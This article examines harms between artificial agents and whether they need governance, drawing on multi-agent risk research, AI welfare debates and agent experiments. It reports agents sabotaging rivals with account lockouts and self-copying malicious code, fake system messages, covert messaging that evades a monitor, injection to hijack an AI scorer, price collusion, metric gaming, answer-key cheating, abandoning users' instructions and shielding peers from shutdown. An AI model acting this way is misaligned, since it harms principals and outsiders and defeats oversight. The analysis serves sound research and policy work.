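# Harms between artificial agents and whether they warrant governance attention

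## What harm between artificial agents is

Harm between artificial agents is damage that one agent does to another's operation, resources, information, body if it has one, or the task it is working on. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. A program that compares flights and books one for a traveller is an artificial agent, unlike a web page that only lists flights. Most recent software agents run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, plan and operate other software. Robots are agents with bodies, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and the carts that move shelves around a warehouse.

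An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system, whether or not they have the same owner. They need not exchange messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) counts agents as interacting even if they only alter a shared environment, so two programs that write to the same disk qualify, as do two cars on the same road. The paper also allows an agent to take its orders from another agent. In practice there is still a person or firm further up the chain who bears the losses.

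Suppose two firms sell the same spare part online. The first has a selling agent that takes orders, reserves stock and sends invoices. The second firm's buying agent places four hundred orders with it under made-up names and pays for none of them. The selling agent reserves the stock, so real customers see that the part has sold out, and some of them go to the second firm. By the time the orders lapse, the first firm's owner has lost a day's sales.

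The buying agent corrupted the selling agent's information, tied up its stock and stopped it from doing its job. It did nothing directly to any person, but the owner lost money and a few customers waited longer for a part. The part of the damage that ends as a loss to principals or bystanders is harm passed on to people. The case is plausible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but milder one, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

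It is easy to run the following situations together:

- An agent harms a person directly. A cleaning robot runs over someone's foot, or a software assistant deletes its user's only copy of a thesis.
- An agent harms another agent, as the buying agent did.
- Several agents cooperate to harm an outsider. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Drivers paid.
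- A group of agents fails though no member attacks any other. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs did not start the fall, on the later studies, but they fed it.

In the strict sense, harm between agents means only that one agent damages another. Group failure should be considered alongside it because it often causes such harm. For example, two delivery robots that each follow a sensible rule can wreck each other when they meet in a doorway, even though neither is hostile.

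### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues, more than forty authors from universities and AI companies, catalogue what they call multi-agent risks, meaning everything that can go wrong because agents interact. They sort the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an aim. Agents share an aim in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, so two agents competing for the same prize do not. Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on different rules of the road. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling to the left, as in India. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without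 this training. Either rule works on its own, and the problem is only that they differ. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to do so.

In a conflict, agents with different aims end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. (Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.) This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of the word. It covers hacking a competitor's system, but also overfishing, where no one attacks anyone. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource only 54% of the time. The false orders also count as conflict, because some of the customers whom the selling agent turned away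 bought nothing from anyone, so the seller lost more than the rival gained.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually secret and harmful to a third party. The third party is normally a person, such as a driver buying petrol, but it can also be an agent. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, copies of GPT-4 tried to pass each other hidden messages while an equally capable model monitored them, and they succeeded undetected 26% of the time.

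Better AI should prevent much miscoordination. But Hammond and colleagues warn that it may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own aims lead them towards the bad outcome, and a more capable agent pursues its aims more effectively.

### When an agent is the damaged party

The authors identify seven risk factors behind these failures, which are conditions that make a failure more likely largely regardless of the agents' goals. They do not sort the factors by who is harmed, but their examples make this fairly easy to do.

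The clearest case is multi-agent security, the weaknesses that appear when many agents interact. Hammond and colleagues call agents "vulnerable extensions of their principals" because an attacker can use an agent to extract its principal's secrets or manipulate it into acting against the principal's wishes. In a small experiment, they further trained Llama 2 7B, a modest open model from Meta, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how text can carry hidden instructions to a language model. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score them, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, but it never tried when it expected a human scorer. In successful attempts, the scorer returned 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10.

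Information asymmetry, where one agent knows something that another does not, gives agents a motive to deceive each other. In a simulated market, a trading agent that learned by trial and error to maximise its profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published reference figure, and so misled everyone else in the market. Network effects are changes in a whole group that follow from small changes in its members or connections. Researchers showed that a single doctored image could spread malicious instructions among up to a million language-model agents through their ordinary exchanges, with each agent harmed by the image going on to harm others. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. Problems of commitment and trust also harm agents, through broken promises and threats.

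The remaining factors are less closely linked to harm between agents. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another and produce feedback loops, as in the 2010 crash. A trading program caught in such a loop can lose its principal's money even though no one targeted it. Selection pressures in training and in the market determine which behaviours survive. Developers who reward agents for beating others, rather than just for doing well, may make them spiteful or deceitful. This explains how an agent becomes harmful, but not whom it harms. Emergent agency means that a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has. The main examples involve harm to people, such as moderation programs that together shift the politics of a social network's users, and the authors admit that they know of no case among advanced agents that poses an obvious risk.

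A footnote in the catalogue defines safety as preventing harm from an entity and security as preventing harm to it. It adds that the authors typically care about harm to an entity to the extent that it leads to harm from that entity. So even a work devoted to interacting agents treats harm to an agent mostly as a step toward some further loss.

### Trust between agents

An agent trusts another when it relies on the other's report or promise without being able to check it. The selling agent did this four hundred times in a morning, treating each order as a promise to pay although it could not inspect the buying agent to see whether payment would follow.

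The agent first loses whatever it staked on the promise, here a day's stock. The later loss may well be bigger. If the owner then has the selling agent demand a deposit from every new customer, some honest buyers will leave, and both sides will lose deals they would have liked. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not take the seller's word, so a sound car may go unsold even though both people would have gained from the sale. Paying an inspector solves the problem, but the fee is also a cost of mistrust.

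Agents are hard to trust because their principals can create them cheaply, run them from anywhere and delete them afterwards, so a cheat can come back under another name. One remedy is a credible commitment, in which an agent binds itself so that breaking its word is impossible or carries a heavy penalty, and the other side believes this. Agents could make some commitments that people can't reliably keep, such as erasing whatever they learned in a negotiation. But a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Ransomware, the malicious software that locks up data until the owner pays, works better when the attacker can prove that payment will bring the data back.

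Relying on other agents can also go wrong when none of them lies. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round they checked how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would presumably lose less at each step, but an agent at the end of a long chain may still act on an inaccurate report.

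### Why safety thinking began with people

Early rules for machines treated only people as possible victims. According to Roger Clarke, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell formulated Asimov's Laws of Robotics in 1940, and the laws first appeared in print in Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people, and the third requires it to protect its own existence, so long as this does not conflict with the other two. No law forbids a robot to harm another robot, so a robot that destroyed another would break none of them unless a person had forbidden it or would be harmed as a result.

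Half a century later, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn the first law into something a program could follow. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, they imagined a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they proposed two kinds of rule. A plan obeys dont-disturb(C) if everything that satisfies condition C when the agent receives its order still satisfies it after each of the agent's actions. A plan obeys restore(C) if C holds again after the last action, unless the goal itself rules that out. Only dont-disturb rules override a direct order.

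In the full disk example, C might be that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before the planning program adds an action to its plan, it checks whether the action would make C false. If deleting a paper would do so, the program can plan to copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free up space instead.

Weld and Etzioni hardly consider other agents. They assume that the agent is "the sole cause of change" in its world, and they list loosening such assumptions among the open problems. Their notation lets a user write a condition that protects another agent's files, but someone would have to think of it. An agent that plans as if it were alone also cannot foresee how another agent will react to being damaged.

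Hammond and colleagues find that the vast majority of AI safety research still concerns a single system, often with a single human. Schroeder de Witt makes a similar complaint but, as one of their co-authors, is not an independent source. Hammond and colleagues give two reasons for the neglect: multi-agent systems were rare, and even the single-agent problem remained unsolved. The second is a weaker reason to wait than it sounds, because making each agent faithful to its principal does not prevent conflict between agents whose principals are at odds. The buying agent, for example, may have done exactly what its owner wanted.

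The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the catalogue in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. That statement is now dated. By August 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had watched their own agents sabotage one another under conflicting instructions, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026).

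### The decision

Regulators, funders and standards bodies have to decide how much governance attention to give harm between agents, in the form of laws, standards, official guidance, testing, enforcement and research money. Their budgets are limited, so whatever they spend on this problem comes out of another, quite possibly work on agents that harm people directly.

Deciding whether harms between artificial agents warrant governance attention starts with a standard for when damage to an agent matters, because an agent that loses a fair contest has also, in a sense, lost something. The next step is to review what agents do to one another in tests, what software agents have done in real use, and what robots have done. Decision-makers can use this evidence to estimate how much of the damage reaches people and how that amount changes as agents multiply. They can then examine where research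 and governance attention goes now, including whether multi-agent risks are among the topics that governance documents cover least, and what existing law already handles. The choice of measures and who should take them comes last, because a new rule is unnecessary for a harm that contract law or computer-crime law already covers.

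## Deciding when damage to an agent matters

There are three reasons to care that one agent damaged another. Each can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

- The agent's principal loses something. This reason holds if the principal ends up worse off than they would have been without the damage, and if the other side had no right to cause the loss.
- The damage spreads to people outside the dealing, who neither own nor instruct either agent. This holds if there is a traceable path from the damaged agent to their loss, and if the loss isn't simply the other side of somebody's fair gain.
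- The damage wrongs the agent itself. This holds only if the agent is a moral patient, a being whose own interests count morally, and if the damage sets back those interests without good reason.

The buying agent's false orders clearly cost the selling agent's principal, the shop's owner, money. If the shop normally sells thirty of the parts a day at a profit of £20 each, the owner has lost up to £600, plus the time it takes to clear the orders, minus the profit from any customers who come back the next day. The damage also reached a few customers, who waited longer for a part. It would have spread much further if the parts had been for hospital ventilators, or if every seller in the trade had started to demand deposits. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone wronged the selling agent. It takes orders and sends invoices, and the size of its owner's loss has no bearing on whether it has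 interests of its own.

The loss to outsiders usually deserves more of a regulator's attention than the loss to the agent's owner. With £600 at stake, the owner has reason to notice the false orders, block the sender and perhaps sue. The customer who waited a day doesn't know why, and neither firm gains much by protecting them. The owner's loss needs public attention mainly when the owner can't deal with it alone, for example because nobody can tell who sent the orders.

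### Wrongful damage and lost sales

Firms damage their rivals every day, and this is mostly how markets are supposed to work. If the second firm had cut its price by a tenth instead of sending false orders, its agent would have won some of the same customers, the selling agent would have failed at the same task, and the owner might have lost the same £600. But the customers would have seen both prices and chosen the cheaper one. The false orders took that choice away because the shop's site showed the part as sold out.

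Damage to a rival's agent is usually wrongful if it comes about in one of these ways:

- An agent deceives the other side, as the buying agent did with its made-up names.
- It intrudes, for example by logging in to a rival's stock records with a stolen password.
- It destroys something, such as another agent's files or another robot's arm.
- It breaks rules that both sides accepted. An online marketplace might let each buyer reserve five items at a time, and an agent might get round the limit with extra accounts.

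If none of these is present, the damage is probably just a lost sale. Whether damage matters also depends on what the parties expect or have agreed to. Negotiators expect some bluffing, so an agent that calls an offer final and then improves it has hardly wronged anyone. Two owners who enter their robots in a fighting contest have agreed to the destruction.

Software agents will also produce cases that existing rules don't cover. For example, an assistant could reserve every table in town and later cancel all but one, using its user's real name and without breaking into any system. Restaurants never needed a rule against this because making forty phone calls was too much trouble. If they now limited each customer to one booking an evening, the same behaviour would be a breach. Much of the line between wrongful damage and competition will probably have to come from rules of this kind.

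Unfair treatment is harder to classify. In one experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to another agent. It did so 51% of the time when the other agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely labelled "Opus 4.8", but only 15% of the time when the other agent was Opus 4.8 falsely labelled "GPT-5.5". The paper gives the example of a lender whose agent gives less credit to customers' agents of one make than to those of another. The lender hasn't deceived anyone or broken into anything, and lenders can generally turn people down. Still, the customer has lost a loan for a reason that has nothing to do with them, so the four tests don't catch everything.

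Whether damage was wrongful matters less when it affects people outside the dealing. If two delivery robots wreck each other in a doorway and block a fire exit, the residents have a complaint even if both robots followed their rules. Fair competition can also hurt outsiders, since staff may lose hours when their shop loses trade to a cheaper rival. Most societies accept this because customers gain from the lower price, whereas nobody gains from a blocked fire exit.

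### Agents with one owner

If the same company owns both agents and uses them for its own work, it bears the loss and can fix the cause. In another experiment by Cassel and colleagues, agents shared a queue for computing time. An agent running Google's model Gemini couldn't get its jobs through, so it sent a fake system message to an agent running Kimi, a Chinese model, claiming that the simulation had ended and telling it to cancel its own jobs. Agents generally saw through such messages. If the trick had worked between two agents owned by one company, the company would have had one job done in place of another. That would be a software fault, which hardly needs a regulator's attention.

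Ownership can be misleading, however, because what matters is whom the agents act for. A cloud provider may run thousands of agents for thousands of customers. If one customer's agent deprives another's of computing time, the second customer loses something, even though the provider owns both agents.

Damage to an agent inside a company can also affect people outside it. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) study what they call functional welfare, which is welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's internal representation of how well it is doing at its goals, whatever the model's moral status. They repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, without otherwise tampering with it. The model showed more signs of frustration and became more likely to break rules, including by reading the answer key, which it did 38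 percentage points more often.

These results are preliminary. If they hold for deployed agents, a reviewing agent that keeps rejecting a coding agent's work could push the coding agent to fake its tests, and the company's customers would get faulty software. So how agents treat each other inside a firm can matter to outsiders even if no agent feels anything.

### Whether damage can wrong an agent

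The remaining reason would hold even if no person lost anything. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for precaution in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argue that some AI systems have a realistic chance of being moral patients by about 2035, and that this is enough to justify modest preparations. They don't claim that any AI system is a moral patient now.

An AI system might come to matter morally in at least two ways. It might be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. If some of its experiences also felt good or bad, it would be sentient, which most people who think about these questions accept as enough for moral patienthood. Alternatively, it might have robust agency, roughly the capacity to set and pursue goals based on its own beliefs and desires. On some views, a being's life goes worse when its desires are frustrated, even if it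 never feels the frustration. Some philosophers explain harm to the dead this way.

The argument that AI systems may soon be moral patients needs three claims. A capacity such as sentience must be enough for moral patienthood, certain computations must be enough for that capacity, and AI systems must soon perform those computations. For sentience, Long and colleagues think it reasonable to give these claims probabilities of 90%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 22.5%. Someone who gave each claim only 25% would still arrive at about 2%. Long and colleagues compare this with the chance of another pandemic, which it would be foolish to ignore.

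The numbers are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the claims are independent. Most of the disagreement is about whether computation is enough for sentience. A sceptic who gives that claim a 1% probability but accepts the authors' other figures gets 0.45%, below the one-in-a-hundred chance that the authors treat as clearly too high to dismiss. The authors cite a survey of consciousness researchers in which over two thirds said that machines could be conscious, or probably could, and only 3% said no. But the question covered any machine at any time, so the survey only loosely supports the claim about computers like today's.

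Precaution is also more complicated with AI systems than with animals. People who wrongly treat AI systems as objects could harm enormous numbers of them, because a company can run many copies of a trained system. But treating them as moral patients when they are not could take money and care away from humans and animals, or give legal rights to systems that then act against human interests. Long and colleagues therefore ask AI companies only to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Some companies have started to do this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the documentation of its Opus 4 model and has let some models end persistently abusive conversations.

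Between agents, the equivalent would be to let an agent break off dealings with another that floods or abuses it. This makes sense even if no agent has interests, because a selling agent that could refuse further orders after the first twenty went unpaid would also have protected its owner. Other welfare measures could be dangerous. Cassel and colleagues point out that earlier work on AI welfare lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as possible harms to AI systems. People also use all four to keep those systems under control. An agent that took these harms seriously might shield another agent from shutdown.

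Even if the selling agent were a moral patient, the buying agent might not have wronged it. Long and colleagues distinguish moral patients, to whom others have duties, from moral agents, who have duties themselves. A hurricane can kill someone without doing wrong because it has no duties. If the buying agent has none either, whoever deployed it is responsible for the wrong. An agent can also be harmed without being wronged. If frustrated desires harm an agent, then an agent that wants to make a sale is harmed whenever it loses one to a cheaper rival. The same happens to human shopkeepers, and people don't usually think the rival has wronged them.

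### Machines as tools

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should build and treat robots, including software assistants, as tools. By "slaves" she means "servants you own". She holds that we have obligations regarding robots but none to them. People determine a robot's goals, she argues, so frustrating those goals can't distress it unless somebody programs it to be distressed. In her view, a person can abuse a robot only in the way they can abuse a car or a piano, by damaging it wastefully.

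Bryson also worries that people who see machines as persons will spend time and money on them that other people need, and that organisations will blame machines for the organisations' own decisions. She holds that damage caused by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if the tool was badly made. Without this rule, when one firm's agent harms another's, both firms could claim that the matter was between the agents.

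Much of Bryson's case is about what people should build, and leaves open what might be possible. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". In a 2016 addition to her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, and infers that nobody should manufacture one. So Bryson agrees with Long and colleagues that it would matter if a machine had interests of its own. They differ more on whether builders can reliably avoid making such a machine.

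Long and colleagues think that consciousness or robust agency could arise as a side effect of making systems more capable. Although the experiments with Gemma don't show that it feels anything, they give this worry some support, since Google presumably did not intend to make a model that acts frustrated. But Jhaveri and colleagues also found that further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking. Builders may therefore be able to train such states away once they find them, as Bryson would want.

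Prescott makes a different objection in *Robots are not just tools*. Robots are tools, but calling them "just" tools rules out other things they might also be, such as companions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a family may feel obliged to protect its AI from deletion because of the AI's role in the family, whether or not it can feel pain. Both points are right, but they are mostly about losses to people. If a rival company's agent deletes a widow's companion program, she loses something that a refund won't replace. That is more reason to care about her loss, but it doesn't show whether the program had interests.

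Newer arguments against machine consciousness often depend on whether a mind has to be alive. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (January 2026) argues that it does. The paper contrasts an organism, which builds itself and has its own drive to survive, with a trained program, whose goals come from outside and whose hardware has no drive to keep it running. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of how to assess AI consciousness, collects further doubts, including those of Aru, Larkum and Shine, who argue from neuroscience that language models lack persistent internal states and don't work as the irreducible causal whole that several theories of consciousness require.

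*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) replies that there is little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial to consciousness. It also notes that brains and current AI systems compute very differently, so one can doubt that today's systems are conscious without making life a requirement. Others object that a machine could only simulate a mind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a film of a brain isn't conscious, but argues that this doesn't rule out consciousness in a physical machine with the right internal causal organisation. These replies weaken the claim that a machine could never be conscious, but they don't show that any existing agent is.

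Some philosophers try to avoid the question of consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a being can have wellbeing without being conscious. A defender of this view must explain why language agents in a virtual world would have welfare but a novelist's characters would not, even if the novelist gives them detailed beliefs and desires and works out step by step what each would do. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also disagreed about whether welfare requires experience. Some thought that an AI system could have welfare without it, while those who thought it was necessary said very little about other possible sources of welfare.

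Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, use the political philosopher John Rawls's standard, which counts as a person anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that a machine could have both capacities without feeling anything. They also think that no current system has both, and that future systems won't unless someone designs them to. On this account, the selling agent isn't a person, and its successors won't become persons without anyone noticing.

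### Copies, pauses and backups

Bryson recommends that builders back up a robot's memory continuously and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. A backup limits the losses from damage but doesn't eliminate them. If the false orders had crashed the selling agent and its owner had restored it from the previous night's copy, the owner would still have lost the day's sales and any real orders that came in after the backup, and customers would still have waited.

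Whether the restored agent has suffered any harm depends on what harm is. If harm consists of bad experiences, any distress before the crash still counts, because restoring an earlier copy removes only the memory of it. If harm consists of frustrated desires, only the sales the agent missed for good still count, because it can go back to filling orders. A pause might do no harm on either view, unless the agent wanted to finish something by a deadline.

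If the shop runs ten copies of the selling agent and a rival deletes one, has the rival killed something, or done about as much as someone who tears one of ten identical posters? This question hardly comes up with people. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether destroying an AI moral patient would be comparable to killing an animal, and what it would mean morally to switch one off temporarily or run two copies of it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would differ too much from us in identity and continued existence for us to simply extend human rights to them. They also note that a model copy that ran for only a few minutes could be sentient, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person.

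A regulator who wanted to protect agents for their own sake would therefore have to decide whether to protect the trained model, a running copy or something else. Until there is better evidence on this and on consciousness, concern for the agents themselves justifies research and easy precautions. But it gives little guidance on which incidents between agents to investigate, whereas losses to people give much more.

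### Words that settle the question too early

Security engineers speak of an attack on a server without implying that the server minds. When the word is applied to agents that write fluently and appear to plead or threaten, it easily suggests that someone has been wronged, and "victim" suggests it more strongly. ThaiCERT's headline about AI agents creating malware to attack each other is an example. The agents were Anthropic's own, so any direct loss was presumably Anthropic's too. A reader who pictures a victim will probably think the incident was worse than that, without having heard any argument that an agent can be a victim.

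It helps to write down who lost what. "The owner of a parts shop lost a day's sales because a rival's agent placed false orders" describes the case without assuming anything about an agent's moral status. If no person or organisation lost anything, the concern is for the agent itself, and whoever raises it needs to argue that the agent is a moral patient.

Damage between agents can matter even if agents are only tools. When one firm's van drives into another's, both vans are tools, but the second firm still wants its van repaired. If that van was carrying insulin, patients may be worse off too. Bryson's view that operators are responsible for the damage their tools do would make little sense if such damage didn't count. A statutory definition of a reportable incident or a safety standard's definition of harm may leave out some of these losses.

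## Testing how agents treat one another

Before anyone can record who lost what, they need to know what agents do to one another. The easiest way to find out is to put several agents in a simulated office or market and watch. Repeated tests have shown that agents will sabotage, cheat and crowd each other out under some conditions, but most of these tests can't show how often those conditions arise.

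### How to build a test

Suppose a standards body wants to know whether a buying agent would flood a rival's selling agent with false orders if nobody told it to. It could build a simulated parts market, put both agents in it and count the false orders. What it finds will depend a lot on choices it makes before the first order goes in:

- How many agents take part, and whether they run on the same model. Copies of one model are the easiest to set up, but a real market will usually mix models from several developers.
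- Whether their tasks are compatible. A buying agent that only has to obtain ten parts has little reason to harm anyone, while one that has to outsell the shop has some. Testers who want a conflict can guarantee one by setting tasks that can't both succeed.
- What the agents share and what they can do to it. If the market doesn't allow unpaid reservations, the buying agent can't tie up any stock.
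- How they can talk. Private messages let agents settle a dispute, but also let them plan a cartel.
- Whether an agent can reach a person. Without this option, an agent that would have asked for help can only fight on or give up.
- What the testers score. They could count false orders, the shop's lost profit, or just which agent ended up with more money.

The testers also need a comparison. If the simulated shop loses £600, the selling agent's own mistakes may account for part of the loss, so they should also run the market without the rival, or with a simple scripted program in its place. They should repeat each version many times, because a language model can behave differently from one run to the next, and a single alarming run shows that something can happen but not that it is common.

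### Three copies and one codebase

The most direct test of harm between agents comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026). The researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a working Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite this program in a new language, which was different for each copy, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The program could only end up in one language, so at most one copy could do what its user had asked. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model. They based the scenario on something they had seen their agents do in real use.

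Every model tested soon treated the other agents as deliberate opponents and began to sabotage them. Agents locked each other's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and planted harmful code that looked as if another agent had written it. Some of this code could copy itself.

The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement. The rest were still unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, the newest model in this test, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens in the second group. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were resolved in one of the three ways within two hours.

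When agents made peace, they often did so by leaving notes in the shared code. They worked out that they had received conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code, apologised and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden from the others.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this, and the run ended in a truce. A company whose agent was locked out of its systems for an hour would want to know what it lost in that hour, whatever the agents agreed afterwards. A better score would also include the work that agents destroyed and the time they lost.

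A truce can also fail the user. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which programming language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. If three departments of a company had sent those agents, two would have found that their agent had given up its assigned task after losing a contest. This is probably better than four hours of sabotage, but worse than an agent stopping, telling its user about the conflict and letting people choose. The truce category includes both the tournaments and this better outcome.

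The 120 runs are enough to estimate how often Mythos 5 reaches a truce in this scenario. Allowing for chance, the true share is somewhere between about 94% and over 99%. But every run repeated one scenario, which the researchers built to produce a conflict, and this limits how far the results apply beyond the experiment. The yearly damage from such clashes is roughly the number of clashes, times the share that turn destructive, times the average loss. The experiment helps estimate only the second of these, and only for one kind of clash.

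The agents also had a lot of power over the shared machine. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had root access, meaning full control, and considered removing the others' access. It called this "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. Most of this sabotage would be impossible if each agent could change only its own files, so the results reflect the permissions as well as the models.

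The copies were identical, and it's harder to say how much that matters. Identical agents may find it easier to make peace, since each can guess how the others reason. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 was more generous to agents it took for copies of itself, so truces might be rarer between different models. But similarity can also make things worse. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

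Hammond and colleagues warned that better AI might make conflict worse. The results of the conflict test partly support that warning. The newest model made peace far more often than the oldest ones, but peacemaking didn't always improve with capability, and more capable models could take forceful action faster. The researchers suspect that much depends on whether a model considers how others will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. Anthropic was testing its own products, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat the experiment, although most of the results Anthropic published are unflattering.

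### Crowding, cartels and false reports

Agents can do a lot of damage without attacking anyone. In another experiment, the same researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. These figures come from a single striking run, so they shouldn't be taken as typical. Each agent was only trying to get its own work done. This is the overfishing kind of conflict, which a simple rule, such as a limit on requests, can often fix. The researchers suggest a shared forum where agents could agree on a procedure, but its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

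Even agents with the same aim wasted each other's work. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together in 12 hours. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals to change the shared code and agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few made it into the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Telling agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

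Agents that coordinate well create a different problem because they can collude. The researchers had between three and eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Every seller paid a wholesale price of 10, and competition should push prices down towards that figure because each seller can win the whole market by going slightly lower. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

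Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price. The stronger sign is how far the price stays above 10. In the version with the private channel, the explicit agreements leave little doubt that the sellers colluded. Customers lose from such a deal, so it isn't strictly harm between agents. But it complicates the obvious remedy for the turf war, which is to let agents talk, because a channel that helps three agents stop wrecking each other's code could also help three sellers fix a price.

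The researchers also tested how easily one agent can mislead another. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the parts overlapped, so a careful agent could notice that the liar kept contradicting the others. The researchers compared each model with two simple strategies, one that trusted every report and one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it.

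Newer models did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The scouts were scripts, so the test measures how vulnerable agents are to lies, not how often they lie. The test also didn't include a liar that adapts. A rival's agent could tell the truth until the decision that mattered, and a listener that relied on past contradictions to spot liars would have no reason to doubt it.

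### Competing vending machines

The vending-machine simulations of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let agents deceive each other. In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money.

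An Arena round in July 2026 is probably the nearest thing to an independent study of conflict between different developers' models. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human names hid which model ran which machine. They could also report each other to the management. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. (Some press reports give Opus 5 a winning balance of $11,182, but that was its average when it ran the business without rivals.)

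The models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could expect to take most of the sales.

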